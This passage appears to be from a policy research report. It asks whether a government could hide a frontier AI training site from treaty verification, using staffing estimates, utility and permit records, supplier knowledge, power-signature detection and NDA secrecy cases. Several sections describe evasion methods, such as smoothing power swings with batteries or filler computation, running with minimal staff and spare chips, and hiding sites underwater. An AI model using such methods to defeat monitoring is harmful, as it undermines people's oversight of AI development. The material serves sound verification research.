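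Estimates for network links differ far more. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an illustrative calculation that assumes each link lasts five years on average, in which case a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure within half an hour. At that rate, Abilene would lose about 220 chip-to-switch links a day. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, Alibaba found that 0.057 percent of such links failed each month, which would mean about eight a day at Abilene. Including the cables between switches at the same rate would bring the total to 23 a day.

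### Technicians per shift

Besides repairing failures that stop a training job, technicians replace fans, power supplies and backup links, and check machines that turn out to be healthy. Suppose this extra work doubles the number of repairs, to between 130 and 360 a day, and each takes three hours of labor, including finding the tray, disconnecting the coolant, swapping the tray, testing the new one and sending the old one back to the maker. The total is then 390 to 1,080 hours of labor a day.

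If each round-the-clock post provides 18 useful hours a day, the site needs 22 to 60 server technicians on duty at any time. Each post takes 4.7 people to fill, so the site would employ about 105 to 280 technicians. The factor of two and the three hours are both guesses, and halving either would halve the result.

Job advertisements suggest a similar number. In April 2025, Oracle was advertising at least 35 technician jobs for Abilene, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle hiring for Abilene, Texas, Stargate data center roles*. Crusoe had only just started on the last six of the eight buildings, so the jobs may have been for the first two. If they were, the same number per building would give 140 technicians for the whole site. Oracle may already have hired others, so 140 is closer to a minimum than a central estimate.

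### A staff for a site like Abilene

The other posts are easier to count, but the counts depend on guesses about how the operator runs the site. The example below has two facility engineers on duty in each of the eight buildings, one for power and one for cooling, and two more in a central control room. Each building has one network technician, mainly because the buildings are too big for one person to cover several. Each building also has one guard, and eight more guards watch the gates, the perimeter and the cameras.

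Abilene's gas plant adds five posts in the example. Crusoe told Bloomberg News that its permanent staff would include turbine operators. Deloitte found that data center companies' job postings for power plant operators rose by 56 percent between 2023 and 2025, while those for electrical technicians rose by more than 180 percent.

| Role | Posts filled around the clock | People | Likely employer |
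|---|---|---|---|
| Facility engineers | 18 | 85 | Operator |
| Server technicians | 22 to 60 | 105 to 280 | Operator |
| Network technicians | 8 | 40 | Operator |
| Managers, planners and logistics staff | Mostly day shift | 60 to 100 | Operator |
| Security guards | 16 | 75 | Contractor |
| Power-plant operators | 5 | 25 | Contractor |
| Electricians, pipefitters, cleaners and field engineers | Mostly day shift | 60 to 120 | Contractor |
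| Total | | 450 to 725 | |

Of these people, 290 to 505 would work for the operator and 160 to 220 for contractors. An operator could therefore accurately announce 400 permanent jobs at a site where 600 people work. The Development Corporation of Abilene's forecast of 400 jobs is consistent with the example if it covers only direct employees.

Oracle's forecast of 1,000 is harder to reconcile with the example. It may include trainees, crews who replace old servers, or more guards than the example assumes. Oracle also has a reason to give a high number, because residents often complain that data centers bring few permanent jobs. But Oracle knows its own staffing plans, and the example could easily be too low by a third. Scaled to 1 GW of facility power, the example comes to about 375 to 600 people and Oracle's forecast to 830.

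### Turnover

Turnover keeps adding to the number of people who have ever worked at a site after it opens. In the Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Recruitment Survey 2025* (2025), data center operators named up to three roles with the highest turnover. Of the 470 operators in the results, 57 percent chose junior and mid-level operations staff and 30 percent chose operations managers. These percentages don't measure how many staff leave each year.

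If a fifth of a 600-person staff left each year and were replaced, 1,200 different people would have worked there after five years. That is far fewer than the 15,000 to 30,000 who may have helped build Abilene, but the operating staff see the site once it is finished.

Replacing them isn't easy. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than half of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates. Only about one in seven operators in the survey had any racks above 50 kilowatts, so most of the answers describe ordinary data centers. An AI site also needs people who can work with liquid-cooled racks, and a secret site couldn't advertise for them as openly as Oracle did.

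### What software and robots can take over

Software already does much of the fault-finding. Meta's engineers built a tool that collects data from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which one is holding up the job. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, it identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. Silent data corruption remains difficult to trace, taking Meta's engineers anywhere from hours to days.

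Software can also make failures less disruptive. At 100,000 chips, restarting the whole job took up to 10 minutes out of every 18, leaving only 44 percent of the time for useful training. Salpekar and colleagues split the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that when a chip fails, only its group stops. This raised useful training time to 80 percent.

Both changes make repairs less urgent, so technicians can work through a list instead of rushing to each fault. But they don't reduce the number of broken parts, and the hours of labor stay about the same. *SIGMA* (2025) reports less work for human operators after fault detection and recovery were automated on about 2,000 AI chips. The longest a large job ran without failing rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July. The paper gives no staff numbers, and much of the saving may be in engineers' time rather than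 technicians'.

Engineers can restart jobs, read error logs and monitor cooling data from another city. This reduces the number of staff needed on site, but a secret project would still have to trust the remote engineers.

Robots could in principle replace trays and clean fiber connectors, but there is little public evidence that they have replaced repair technicians at any frontier-scale site. Oracle's 2026 forecast of more than a thousand people per site doesn't suggest that it expects them to soon. If robots did half of the server repairs in the example, they would eliminate about 50 to 140 jobs, or between a tenth and a fifth of the staff. Operators are also cautious about automation. Donnellan and colleagues found that expectations of AI's benefits in data center operations fell slightly in 2026, and that operators trusted it most for low-risk tasks such as analyzing sensor data.

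### Running with almost nobody on site

At the extreme, a "lights-out" data center runs with no staff inside. Microsoft tried this with Project Natick, a sealed capsule of 864 servers that spent two years on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. Less than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft attributed the lower rate to the dry nitrogen inside and to the absence of people who might bump into equipment or pull out cables.

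In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether a government could hide a frontier training run in underwater data centers. They considered a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s, which would draw 150 to 200 MW and fill 75 to 100 capsules. They found power and cooling manageable. The worst obstacle was repair, since technicians regularly have to unplug and reseat the transceivers that connect fiber cables to switches, or clean dust off the fibers. The nitrogen used in Natick, Microsoft's underwater data center trial, wouldn't prevent these optical failures, and Natick's servers had no AI chips.

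They conclude that only a well-resourced state could do it, by installing many spare links and chips and accepting long delays. They think a government would find it easier to hide a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can reach the machines.

Their evidence on failures is mostly from 2024, including the Llama 3 record, and they don't estimate how much spare hardware a site would need. At the failure rates above, 65 to 180 of Abilene's 100,000 trays would fail each day. If nobody replaced them, the site would lose roughly 6 to 16 percent of its chips in a 100-day training run and 21 to 48 percent in a year. Failed switches would also cut off some healthy chips. Training in separate groups of chips would let the unaffected groups continue, so a single run without repairs looks expensive but possible. Going years without repairs would waste a large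 part of the site.

A secret operator on land could take a less extreme approach by installing 10 to 20 percent more chips than it needed and sending in a repair crew of perhaps 20 people between runs. The site in the example could run with about 220 people if it had half as many facility engineers, a minimal day staff, and the same number of guards and power-plant operators. The extra chips would need more power and cooling, and the operator might well want more guards than a commercial site has.

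## What plans, equipment and power use reveal to utilities and suppliers

Even a site that needed only 220 staff would depend on outsiders for its power and equipment. Many of these outsiders never see a server, but they have to know the site's size to do their jobs. Its purpose is much harder to work out, because the same transformer could feed a bitcoin mine or an AI cluster, and a cluster built for training can also serve users.

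### Following a request for power

An interconnection request includes the location, the number of megawatts the customer wants and the dates it wants them by. It usually goes first to a utility account manager for large customers. Transmission planners then simulate the grid with the new load to see which lines would overload and whether the voltage would stay stable. For a load this large, engineers at the regional grid operator also run or review the studies. Substation and protection engineers design the connection, lawyers and rate specialists write the contract, and buyers order the transformers. Nearly all of these people work with the megawatt figure. The crews who build the substation may not, but they can read the ratings on the transformers' nameplates.

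Grid planners now ask large power users for more than the number of megawatts they need. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviews the new rules. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has told planners to use a computer model that shows when a load will disconnect after a voltage dip and how it will come back. The model's settings come from equipment makers and from a questionnaire filled in by the site's operator. Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, wants versions of the model as planned, as built and as finally left. The settings for the battery systems and server power supplies reveal to anyone who reads them that the customer is running computers.

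The headcounts below are guesses for a 1 GW site, based on the tasks involved rather than on any utility's staffing records. The last row assumes that the utility and the grid operator each staff two desks around the clock to watch the load. That takes an assumed 4.7 people per desk, plus a few analysts.

| Team | What its members see | People |
|---|---|---|
| Account managers and executives | Megawatts, schedule, customer's legal name | 5 to 10 |
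| Transmission planners, including the grid operator's | Megawatts, location, electrical model of the site | 10 to 25 |
| Substation, line and protection engineers | Megawatts, voltage, site layout | 15 to 30 |
| Lawyers, rate specialists and buyers | Megawatts under contract, payment guarantees | 10 to 20 |
| Construction and metering crews | Size of the transformers and lines | 50 to 150 |
| Control-room operators and load analysts | Power use from moment to moment | 20 to 40 |

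That makes 110 to 275 people, and 40 to 85 of them know the megawatts before any crew arrives.

Utilities and suppliers learn what a site is for mostly from the customer. In the procedures Cheerla examined, no step compares the submitted model with how the finished site behaves. High power use alone doesn't identify an AI data center, because bitcoin mines also fill buildings with computers and draw hundreds of megawatts. Since January 2023, at least 100 MW of load has dropped off the Texas grid during a disturbance on 32 occasions, 28 of which involved cryptocurrency mining. Abilene was first planned for bitcoin mining and ordinary computing, so an engineer who worked on the original 200 MW in 2021 would have known the scale but been wrong about the site's eventual purpose.

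Grid operators also learn about large loads when faults occur. On July 22, 2026, a single line fault on Dominion's grid in Virginia caused data centers drawing about 3,800 MW to switch to backup power. A load that drops off the grid after a brief voltage dip and returns minutes or hours later probably belongs to a data center or a mine. Cheerla notes that wide-area sensors can detect such losses from the voltage alone, so others besides the local utility may notice them.

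A site with its own gas plant can avoid dealing with most of these teams, but it needs a pipeline. A 1 GW plant burns very roughly 150 to 230 million cubic feet of gas a day, and the pipeline company's planners could estimate the plant's power output from that volume.

### From megawatts to chips

The utility's figure is facility power. Dividing it by 1.2 to 1.5 gives the IT power, and dividing that by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips. The power needed per chip is higher than the chip's own rating because it includes a share of the power used by the server, network and storage. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI works out most of this overhead from data sheets. For other chips, it multiplies the rating by 1.74, a factor based on the specifications of Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. By that factor, a Blackwell chip rated at 1,200 watts needs about 2.1 kilowatts, or about 480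 chips per megawatt of IT power.

Meta's own planning gives almost the same number. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe how the company fitted Blackwell chips into a 150 MW data center. It calculated that it could run 74,000 of them at full power, or 490 per megawatt. So the conversion works well for someone who knows which chip the site will use and how hard it will run. Meta chose to hold each chip to 960 watts, which made room for 86,000 and gave 11 percent more computing in total. (It installed about 83,000, because of other limits such as the size of the network switches.)

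The estimate is much worse without knowing the chip. A server with eight H100s uses up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which works out to about 770 H100s per megawatt. Meta's planning figure, which allows for storage and other support, is 720. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million H100-equivalents on 1,400 MW of IT power at the campus that Vantage calls Frontier, or about 2,600 per megawatt, more than three times as many. Within that campus, the ratio rises from 2,200 in the first building to about 3,000 in the last because Epoch AI expects newer chips in the later buildings.

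Chinese chips widen the range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW at a site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* covers a Nebraska site with several generations of Google's own chips. The table also includes Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene. Meta's figures compare chips by training speed and the others by rated operations, but the two methods give similar results for Blackwell chips.

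| Site or plan | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Meta, planned with H100s | 150 | 108,000 | 720 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Stargate Abilene, 2026 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Meta, planned with Blackwell chips at 960 watts | 150 | about 206,000 | 1,380 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 395 | 904,000 | 2,290 |
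| Stargate Shackelford, projected for 2028 | 1,400 | 3,623,000 | 2,590 |

A planner who received a request for 1,000 MW of facility power could therefore expect anything from about 510,000 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents, or as few as 320,000 if the site used Huawei's chips. That is precise enough for some purposes, since even the lowest figure is more than three times the 100,000-H100 cluster that Teague and colleagues used as their example of a frontier training run. But if a treaty capped each site at a million H100-equivalents, the planner couldn't tell from the power request alone whether this site complied.

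Another weakness of power as a clue is that a site can become much more capable by replacing older chips, without needing more power from the utility. Epoch AI expects Omaha's IT power to grow by 158 MW between 2026 and 2028, and its computing capacity by 705,000 H100-equivalents. If all the new capacity came from chips running on the added power, those chips would have to supply about 4,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, far more than Shackelford's. Epoch AI probably expects Google to replace older chips at Omaha as well.

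### Registrations, permits and drawings

Texas requires developers to register large building projects so that the state can check access for people with disabilities, and it publishes the registrations online. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Abilene Building 9* (2025) covers the first of the two extra buildings that Microsoft has since taken over. It describes a single-story data center of 738,382 square feet, expected to cost $6.3 billion, with construction scheduled from February 2026 to April 2027. It names Abilene DC9, LLC as the owner and lists contacts with phone numbers, but it gives no figures for power, cooling or chips.

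An outsider who estimated Building 9's power from its floor area would probably get less than half the true figure. The original Abilene buildings each have about 500,000 square feet and 103 MW of IT power. At the same density, Building 9 would have about 150 MW, but Epoch AI's projection for the two extra buildings works out to 336 MW each.

Cost is also a poor guide to a building's power capacity. Epoch AI estimates $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power for construction, or $38 billion with the computers included. The $6.3 billion could therefore mean 525 MW without computers or 166 MW with them. The registration calls the building "Core & Shell", which suggests that the figure leaves out the computers, but 525 MW is much too high. For the first two Abilene buildings, the same method gives too low a figure. They were estimated to cost about $292 million each before fitting out, which at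 $12 billion per gigawatt would mean just 24 MW each.

These registrations are more useful for finding a site and estimating its timeline. For Shackelford, Epoch AI takes the completion date the developer registered for each of ten buildings and adds six months for commissioning and installation.

Air-quality permits reveal more about a site's scale because they usually list every backup generator with its capacity, and developers often buy enough generators to power the whole site. Epoch AI warns that developers of the largest AI sites increasingly buy fewer, so a generator count can understate a site's power. The applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Perhaps 20 to 50 plan reviewers, fire officials, air and water engineers and planning staff handle these documents for a large campus, though this is also a guess.

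The architects and engineers who prepare the drawings see more than the officials do. Electrical drawings give the load of each row of racks, and mechanical drawings show where coolant enters the hall. Someone who has both can usually tell that the racks will hold AI chips, but not whether the chips will train models. For a 1 GW campus, perhaps 50 to 150 designers would see enough of the plans to work this out.

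A government could exempt a secret site's paperwork from publication or handle the permits itself, so the few dozen officials might know what the public could not look up.

### How well outsiders can estimate a site

Epoch AI's work shows how much someone can learn without a contact inside the project. Once its researchers locate a site, they count the cooling equipment. "If you want to estimate power, cooling is pretty useful," Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media for *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

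Epoch AI uses the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate the size and number of a unit's fans to the heat it can remove. It multiplies that heat by the number of units to get the site's cooling capacity, then divides by an allowance for heat from lights and power equipment to get IT power. To get facility power, it multiplies IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies or 1.4 for other owners.

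At one building on Google's Omaha campus, researchers saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity. In other cases with a reference value, the estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that value. These comparisons make the estimation model look more accurate than they should, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference data.

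Misidentifying the equipment can also make the method badly wrong. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Using several kinds of evidence helps catch such errors. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates based on company reports, cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and it settled on 147 MW. Eight buildings at that rate come to 1,176 MW, close to Crusoe's 1.2 GW.

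The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applies similar methods to two sites. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's project, so it isn't an independent test of the cooling model. At SpaceXAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the cooling equipment implied a capacity of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published 300 MW. The substations gave a better estimate. The local utility had said that one would supply 150 MW, and the author inferred the same for another of about the same size. The utility later announced figures of 142 and 150 MW.

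Images can also show that official papers and company announcements are wrong or out of date. Images from a flight over Colossus in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, when the company had been offered permits for 15. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structure of its 100 MW data center was complete. But a satellite image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and steelwork was still going up in August.

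Finding an unknown site is harder than measuring a known one. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because many industrial buildings look alike. Epoch AI found one after learning that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers searched images of the county and recognized a design they had already seen in Indiana. In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 15 percent a year earlier, though the true share could be between 30 and 79 percent. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and has looked mostly in the United States.

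Satellite images reveal little about what a data center is for. Images taken before the roof goes on may show where rows of racks will stand, but they don't show the chips, and Epoch AI sometimes can't tell which company uses them.

### Racks, cooling and the back-end network

People who supply equipment for the server halls have better evidence of what the site is for. An ordinary rack uses about 10 kilowatts, so an order for busways or coolant units to serve thousands of 100-kilowatt racks strongly suggests AI chips. Scientific supercomputers also have dense, liquid-cooled racks, but a whole machine typically draws tens of megawatts rather than hundreds.

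A data center without a liquid-cooling plant can still run AI. Meta put its 83,000 Blackwell chips in five of its traditional air-cooled buildings, each with about 30 MW. Every rack of 36 chips has two more racks beside it that move heat from the coolant into the room's air. An engineer who knew only the building's cooling plant would have thought it was an ordinary data center, but the suppliers of the racks would have known it wasn't.

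The back-end network, which connects the chips to each other, is the strongest physical sign that many chips will work together on large jobs. In Meta's cluster, each chip has a connection of 800 gigabits a second to the other chips and only 200 to the ordinary network. The back-end network has three layers of switches and takes 8 to 9 percent of the site's power. Ardestani and colleagues allow 5.75 switches for every 72 chips, so the cluster needs about 6,600 switches, plus 166,000 network cards. A sales engineer who designs a network like that knows roughly how many chips will work together.

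Serving users doesn't require a fast network across the whole site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. Such groups could answer users' questions efficiently but would struggle to contribute to a large training run. A buyer who pays for fast links among 80,000 chips therefore probably wants to train models, or at least to have the option. Ardestani and colleagues say that their cluster can both train models and serve users, so the network shows what a site can do but not what it is doing on a given day.

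### Order desks and field engineers

A large campus needs about a dozen kinds of major equipment, including transformers, switchgear, generators, batteries, chillers, coolant units, servers, switches and optical parts. If the builder uses two suppliers for each, and five to ten people at each supplier handle the whole order, then 120 to 240 people in sales, scheduling and shipping know a good deal about the site. This figure is a guess and excludes factory workers, who may see only identical parts.

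What these people can infer depends on what they sell. A transformer salesperson knows the megawatts but may know nothing about the computers. A salesperson for coolant distribution units knows the approximate IT power and knows that the racks use liquid cooling. A 1 GW campus with Abilene's ratio of IT to facility power would need about 340 of these units at 2 MW each. The chip maker knows the model and quantity, often long before the chips arrive. Six to 12 months before a new chip is generally available, Meta has to decide how many to buy and how to power them, using data from the vendor.

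A large customer may order chips for several campuses at once. The sales team then knows the total but not how many chips each campus will get, which the shipping staff learn later from the delivery addresses. Scher and Thiergart recommend that a treaty concentrate on tracking chips rather than on finding secret data centers, partly because so few companies make the chips.

Field engineers see the installed equipment. A generator technician can count the engines in a row and multiply by the rating on the nameplate to get the row's total capacity. A cooling engineer who connects the coolant units stands a few meters from the racks. Server engineers handle the chips and know which model they are, though one who replaces only a few trays may not know how many chips the site has. Network engineers probably learn the most, because they need a map of the back-end network to trace faults, and that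 map shows how many chips the network connects.

Over the project, 50 to 150 field engineers might visit a 1 GW campus. Perhaps 20 to 60 of them would work on the servers or the back-end network and be able to judge both the campus's scale and its purpose. Both ranges are guesses. A vendor's support staff in another city may learn as much from a customer's error logs. If a log shows one job stopping on 50,000 chips at once, the job was almost certainly training.

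### What the power use shows

Ordinary cloud data centers run millions of small jobs that start and stop at different times, so their total load changes slowly, over minutes or hours. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, stop to exchange results, and start again. Power use falls during each exchange, and each cycle usually lasts from one second to tens of seconds.

Estimates of the size of the drop vary. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that an H100 falls from 700 watts to about 100, which reduces demand on the grid by 667 watts once power supply losses are included. For 100,000 chips, the drop is 66.7 MW, or about half of what they draw. *EasyRider* (2026) gives a much larger drop of 80 to 95 percent for large clusters, within a fraction of a second. Other published descriptions of AI power use suggest about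 30 percent. Software may explain part of the difference, because chips are less idle when a job exchanges results while it is still calculating.

Few public measurements exist to settle the matter. In a March 2026 discussion published by NASPI (2026), a grid measurement group, one participant said that very few recordings from real data centers were public.

Vanfretti (2026) analyzed power swings at a substation on Dominion's grid that feeds a data center. Data from a longer period showed that the load itself was cycling. The swings had at first looked like a sign of grid instability because they appeared after a nearby line went out of service. Cheerla puts the rhythm at about 0.40 cycles a second, or one every two and a half seconds, and attributes it to the computers' workload, but doesn't identify that workload as training.

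The rhythm alone can't identify it either. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured one Nvidia A100 chip and found that its power controller caused swings at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever the load varied. That range includes the 0.40 recorded on Dominion's grid, though the swings from thousands of separate chips should mostly cancel out. In another episode on that grid, a much faster oscillation lasted about two hours, and the data center's owner traced it to the battery backup equipment.

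Heavy industry can also cause sharp swings in power use. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that an official at Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the state, compared AI data centers to steel mills. But a furnace melting scrap draws power much less regularly than a training run, so a long recording should be enough to tell them apart.

Distinguishing training from serving users is harder. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) suggests that serving causes smaller power swings because fewer servers work in step. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a program could tell the two apart in simulated power readings. In each five-minute recording, one large job used 90 percent of the AI power and several small training jobs used the rest. The large job was training in half of the recordings and serving users in the other half. The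 program looked for a regular rhythm near one cycle a second and tracked it as it sped up or slowed down. It detected at least 96 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the serving recordings.

The result is impressive, but the researchers had to invent the serving load and haven't checked it against a real site. They also note that some serving is regular. Servers that only read users' prompts, or work through a large batch of questions overnight, may have a similar rhythm, as may some programs unrelated to AI. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to identify a chip's work from its power use if a state was trying to deceive inspectors. Kimpson and colleagues found that an operator could disguise some training runs, but only by using much more computing power to get the same result.

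Utilities may already own suitable instruments. The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Billing meters are far too slow, and SCADA, the routine monitoring system, is also too slow because it typically takes a reading every few seconds. But many transmission substations have phasor measurement units, which report 30 or 60 times a second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from the US government laboratory PNNL, finds that these units work very well for slow oscillations, which would include a rhythm of one cycle a second, and less well for fast ones.

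SCADA readings may still be useful for detecting training jobs spread over several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that when one job runs on several campuses, the loads at their substations rise and fall together. The loads of two unrelated factories would be unlikely to do so. But a utility would have to look for the pattern, and probably only a handful of analysts among the 20 to 40 people who watch a site's load would know how.

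Many operators will smooth the load before it reaches the utility's instruments because large swings can damage equipment and destabilize the grid, not because they want secrecy. Southern Company limits swings to 10 MW at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* calculates a swing of 24.9 MW at the main frequency for 100,000 H100s in training, so a cluster of that size would have to cut its swings by more than half to meet that limit.

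Meta uses software to keep its chips' power use nearly constant by running meaningless calculations whenever they would otherwise be idle. This slows training by less than 3 percent. In measurements of a cluster filling a whole region of data centers, the power pulses from training disappeared.

Batteries can have the same effect by charging while the chips wait and discharging while they calculate. Kimpson and colleagues tested partial smoothing but didn't simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load. Removing half of the swing at frequencies near the training rhythm hardly affected detection. Removing 90 to 100 percent of it cut the detection rate to between 45 and 63 percent when done at the frequencies where it had the most effect. A meter on the battery, or between the battery and the chips, would still record the full rhythm. Inspectors with access to the site could install either,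 but a utility normally measures only where the site connects to the grid.

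## What workers and officials are told, and what they have disclosed

An engineer who recognizes a training run in a site's power readings may still do nothing. To expose a secret site, someone has to work out what it is, care enough to act, and tell a person who will listen. In the known cases, nearly all American, many people took only some of these steps.

Many of them had signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal certain information. NDAs are common in construction and AI infrastructure, where managers say the agreements protect trade secrets.

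### Electricians and a truck driver at Abilene

For TIME's June 2026 investigation of the two Stargate sites in Abilene, Chow interviewed three people who had worked there. Two were electricians who had signed NDAs and would speak only anonymously. They complained that handwashing stations didn't always work, that managers called cold drinking water a "luxury", and that workers lost their fans during the Texas summer. One said they were expected to do lower-quality work than at other sites.

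The two electricians took a legal risk to talk about conditions that were hurting them and their colleagues. The article doesn't quote either of them on the number of chips or the power supply, but that is only weak evidence that they would keep such things secret, because President Trump had announced Stargate from the White House in January 2025 and the companies had been publicizing Abilene ever since. One electrician blamed the pressure on "the whole AI race" and the need to catch up with Google, so he knew what the buildings were for.

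The third was Daniel Gonzalez, a truck driver who spoke under his own name. He says a chain struck him on the head while he was delivering a concrete box full of electrical components, and he is suing two contractors. He went back to the site several times after the injury, but he told Chow that he doesn't spend much time thinking about what the data centers are for. To him they are one more job in a 25-year career.

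Accidents also left records that Chow could use without any worker breaking an NDA. Federal safety files described three workers' leg fractures in 2025, and the sheriff's logs listed 14 emergency calls from the first site since December 2024. But the logs sent to TIME omit the injury of a concrete driver who is also suing, and the federal safety agency said it was unaware of a worker's death on the site that police had recorded. At an undeclared site, similar files would show that something large was being built, but probably not that it was for AI, and a government could keep its own files closed.

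Immigration status may have given some workers a stronger reason than an NDA to stay silent. One electrician alleged that the site had undocumented workers who were too scared to speak out about anything. Crusoe replied that it hires only people authorized to work in the United States.

### Workers who care what they are building

Other electricians care a lot about what they build. WIRED's *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts* describes arguments on an electricians' forum about whether data center work is ethical. A union member named Ryan said he would find it very hard to accept such a job even after long unemployment. He distrusts the companies and the governments they operate under. Others on the forum answered that work is work.

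People like Ryan turn the jobs down, so the crew at a publicly known AI site probably contains fewer objectors than the trade as a whole. At a secret site, some objectors would find out what they were building only after they had started, and they might be more likely to report it than anyone at Abilene.

An electrician in the Midwest, who was willing to take a pay cut to get into data center work, told WIRED that he no longer tells people what he does because it ruins his dates. He worried about AI himself, mostly about scams and corporate greed. He asked for anonymity because his employer hadn't authorized him to speak to reporters.

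Workers may talk more freely to their neighbors than to the press. Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps data center developers communicate with residents, said at a conference in November 2026 that the workers on a project "tell the whole town". She called such projects the "worst kept secret ever", according to Saxena (2026) in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* She was speaking generally, not describing a documented case, but her claim is plausible because workers have little reason to hide an ordinary job from friends.

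### Officials who knew and didn't tell

Local officials usually hear about a data center long before construction workers do, and their behavior is much better documented. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states for NBC News. In most cases, local officials had signed NDAs and had dealt with what appeared to be shell companies, which large companies use to buy land or sign papers without revealing their names. Five elected officials said the NDAs stopped them from informing their constituents. The sociologist Eric Bonds studied 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers and found NDAs in 25. He thinks the true number is higher because some agreements may not count as public records.

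A man who wouldn't give his name offered Timothy Grosser $10 million for his 250-acre farm in Mason County, Kentucky. He said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" but refused to name it or say what it would build. Grosser could have learned a little more by signing an NDA. He declined, so he was free to describe the offer to NBC, but the people who knew more had agreed not to talk. Of the 20 residents who received offers, 18 signed contracts to sell.

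Tyler McHugh, who runs the county's industrial development authority, told Kainz he would announce everything he knew through a megaphone if he could. He kept quiet because he feared a public fight would drive the company away. The mayor of St. Charles, Missouri, pleaded with developers for months to let him share details of "Project Cumulus", but they refused, and he stayed bound by the confidentiality agreement.

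The same thing happened on a larger scale in Louisiana, where Type Investigations (2026) found that at least 50 public officials had signed NDAs with the state's economic development agency since early 2024. The agreements covered many kinds of projects, with code names such as "Project Gondor". Meta also required everyone involved in negotiations over its Hyperion campus to sign a separate NDA. Only three of the 50 officials responded when reporters tried to ask them about the agreements. State representative Danny McCormick, who hadn't signed an NDA, says he knew nothing about Amazon's plan to build in his parish until the governor announced it.

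Rumors still got out. A Shreveport resident heard in November 2025, three months before the Amazon announcement, that a data center might be coming, but none of the officials she asked would answer. In Rapides Parish, residents heard rumors in late 2025 about a project that officials called "Project Lightning" or "Project Pixel". According to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), some officials had signed NDAs a year earlier, and the state didn't announce the 300 MW campus until May 2026. Under an AI agreement, a rumor like this could be enough to make inspectors look at satellite images of the parish.

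### How long the silence lasted

The table shows how long officials in five places knew about a project, or had signed an NDA, before the public learned that it was a data center. The Wisconsin dates come from Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* (2026), and the Arizona dates come from local news reports.

| Place | Officials' involvement began | Public learned of a data center | Delay |
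|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver Dam, Wisconsin | December 2023 | February 2025 | 14 months |
| Menomonie, Wisconsin | February 2024 | July 2025 | 17 months |
| Rapides Parish, Louisiana | December 2024 | May 2026 | 17 months |
| Pima County, Arizona | 2023 | Late spring 2025 | About 2 years |
| DeForest, Wisconsin (no NDA) | March 2025 or earlier | October 2025 | At least 7 months |

DeForest's officials kept quiet for at least seven months without an NDA, so ordinary discretion among people planning a development may explain some of the delay elsewhere. In each place, the secrecy covered negotiations among officials, developers and perhaps a few landowners, before a large construction crew was at work. The table is therefore evidence that a small group can keep quiet for a year or two, but it doesn't show what thousands of construction workers would do.

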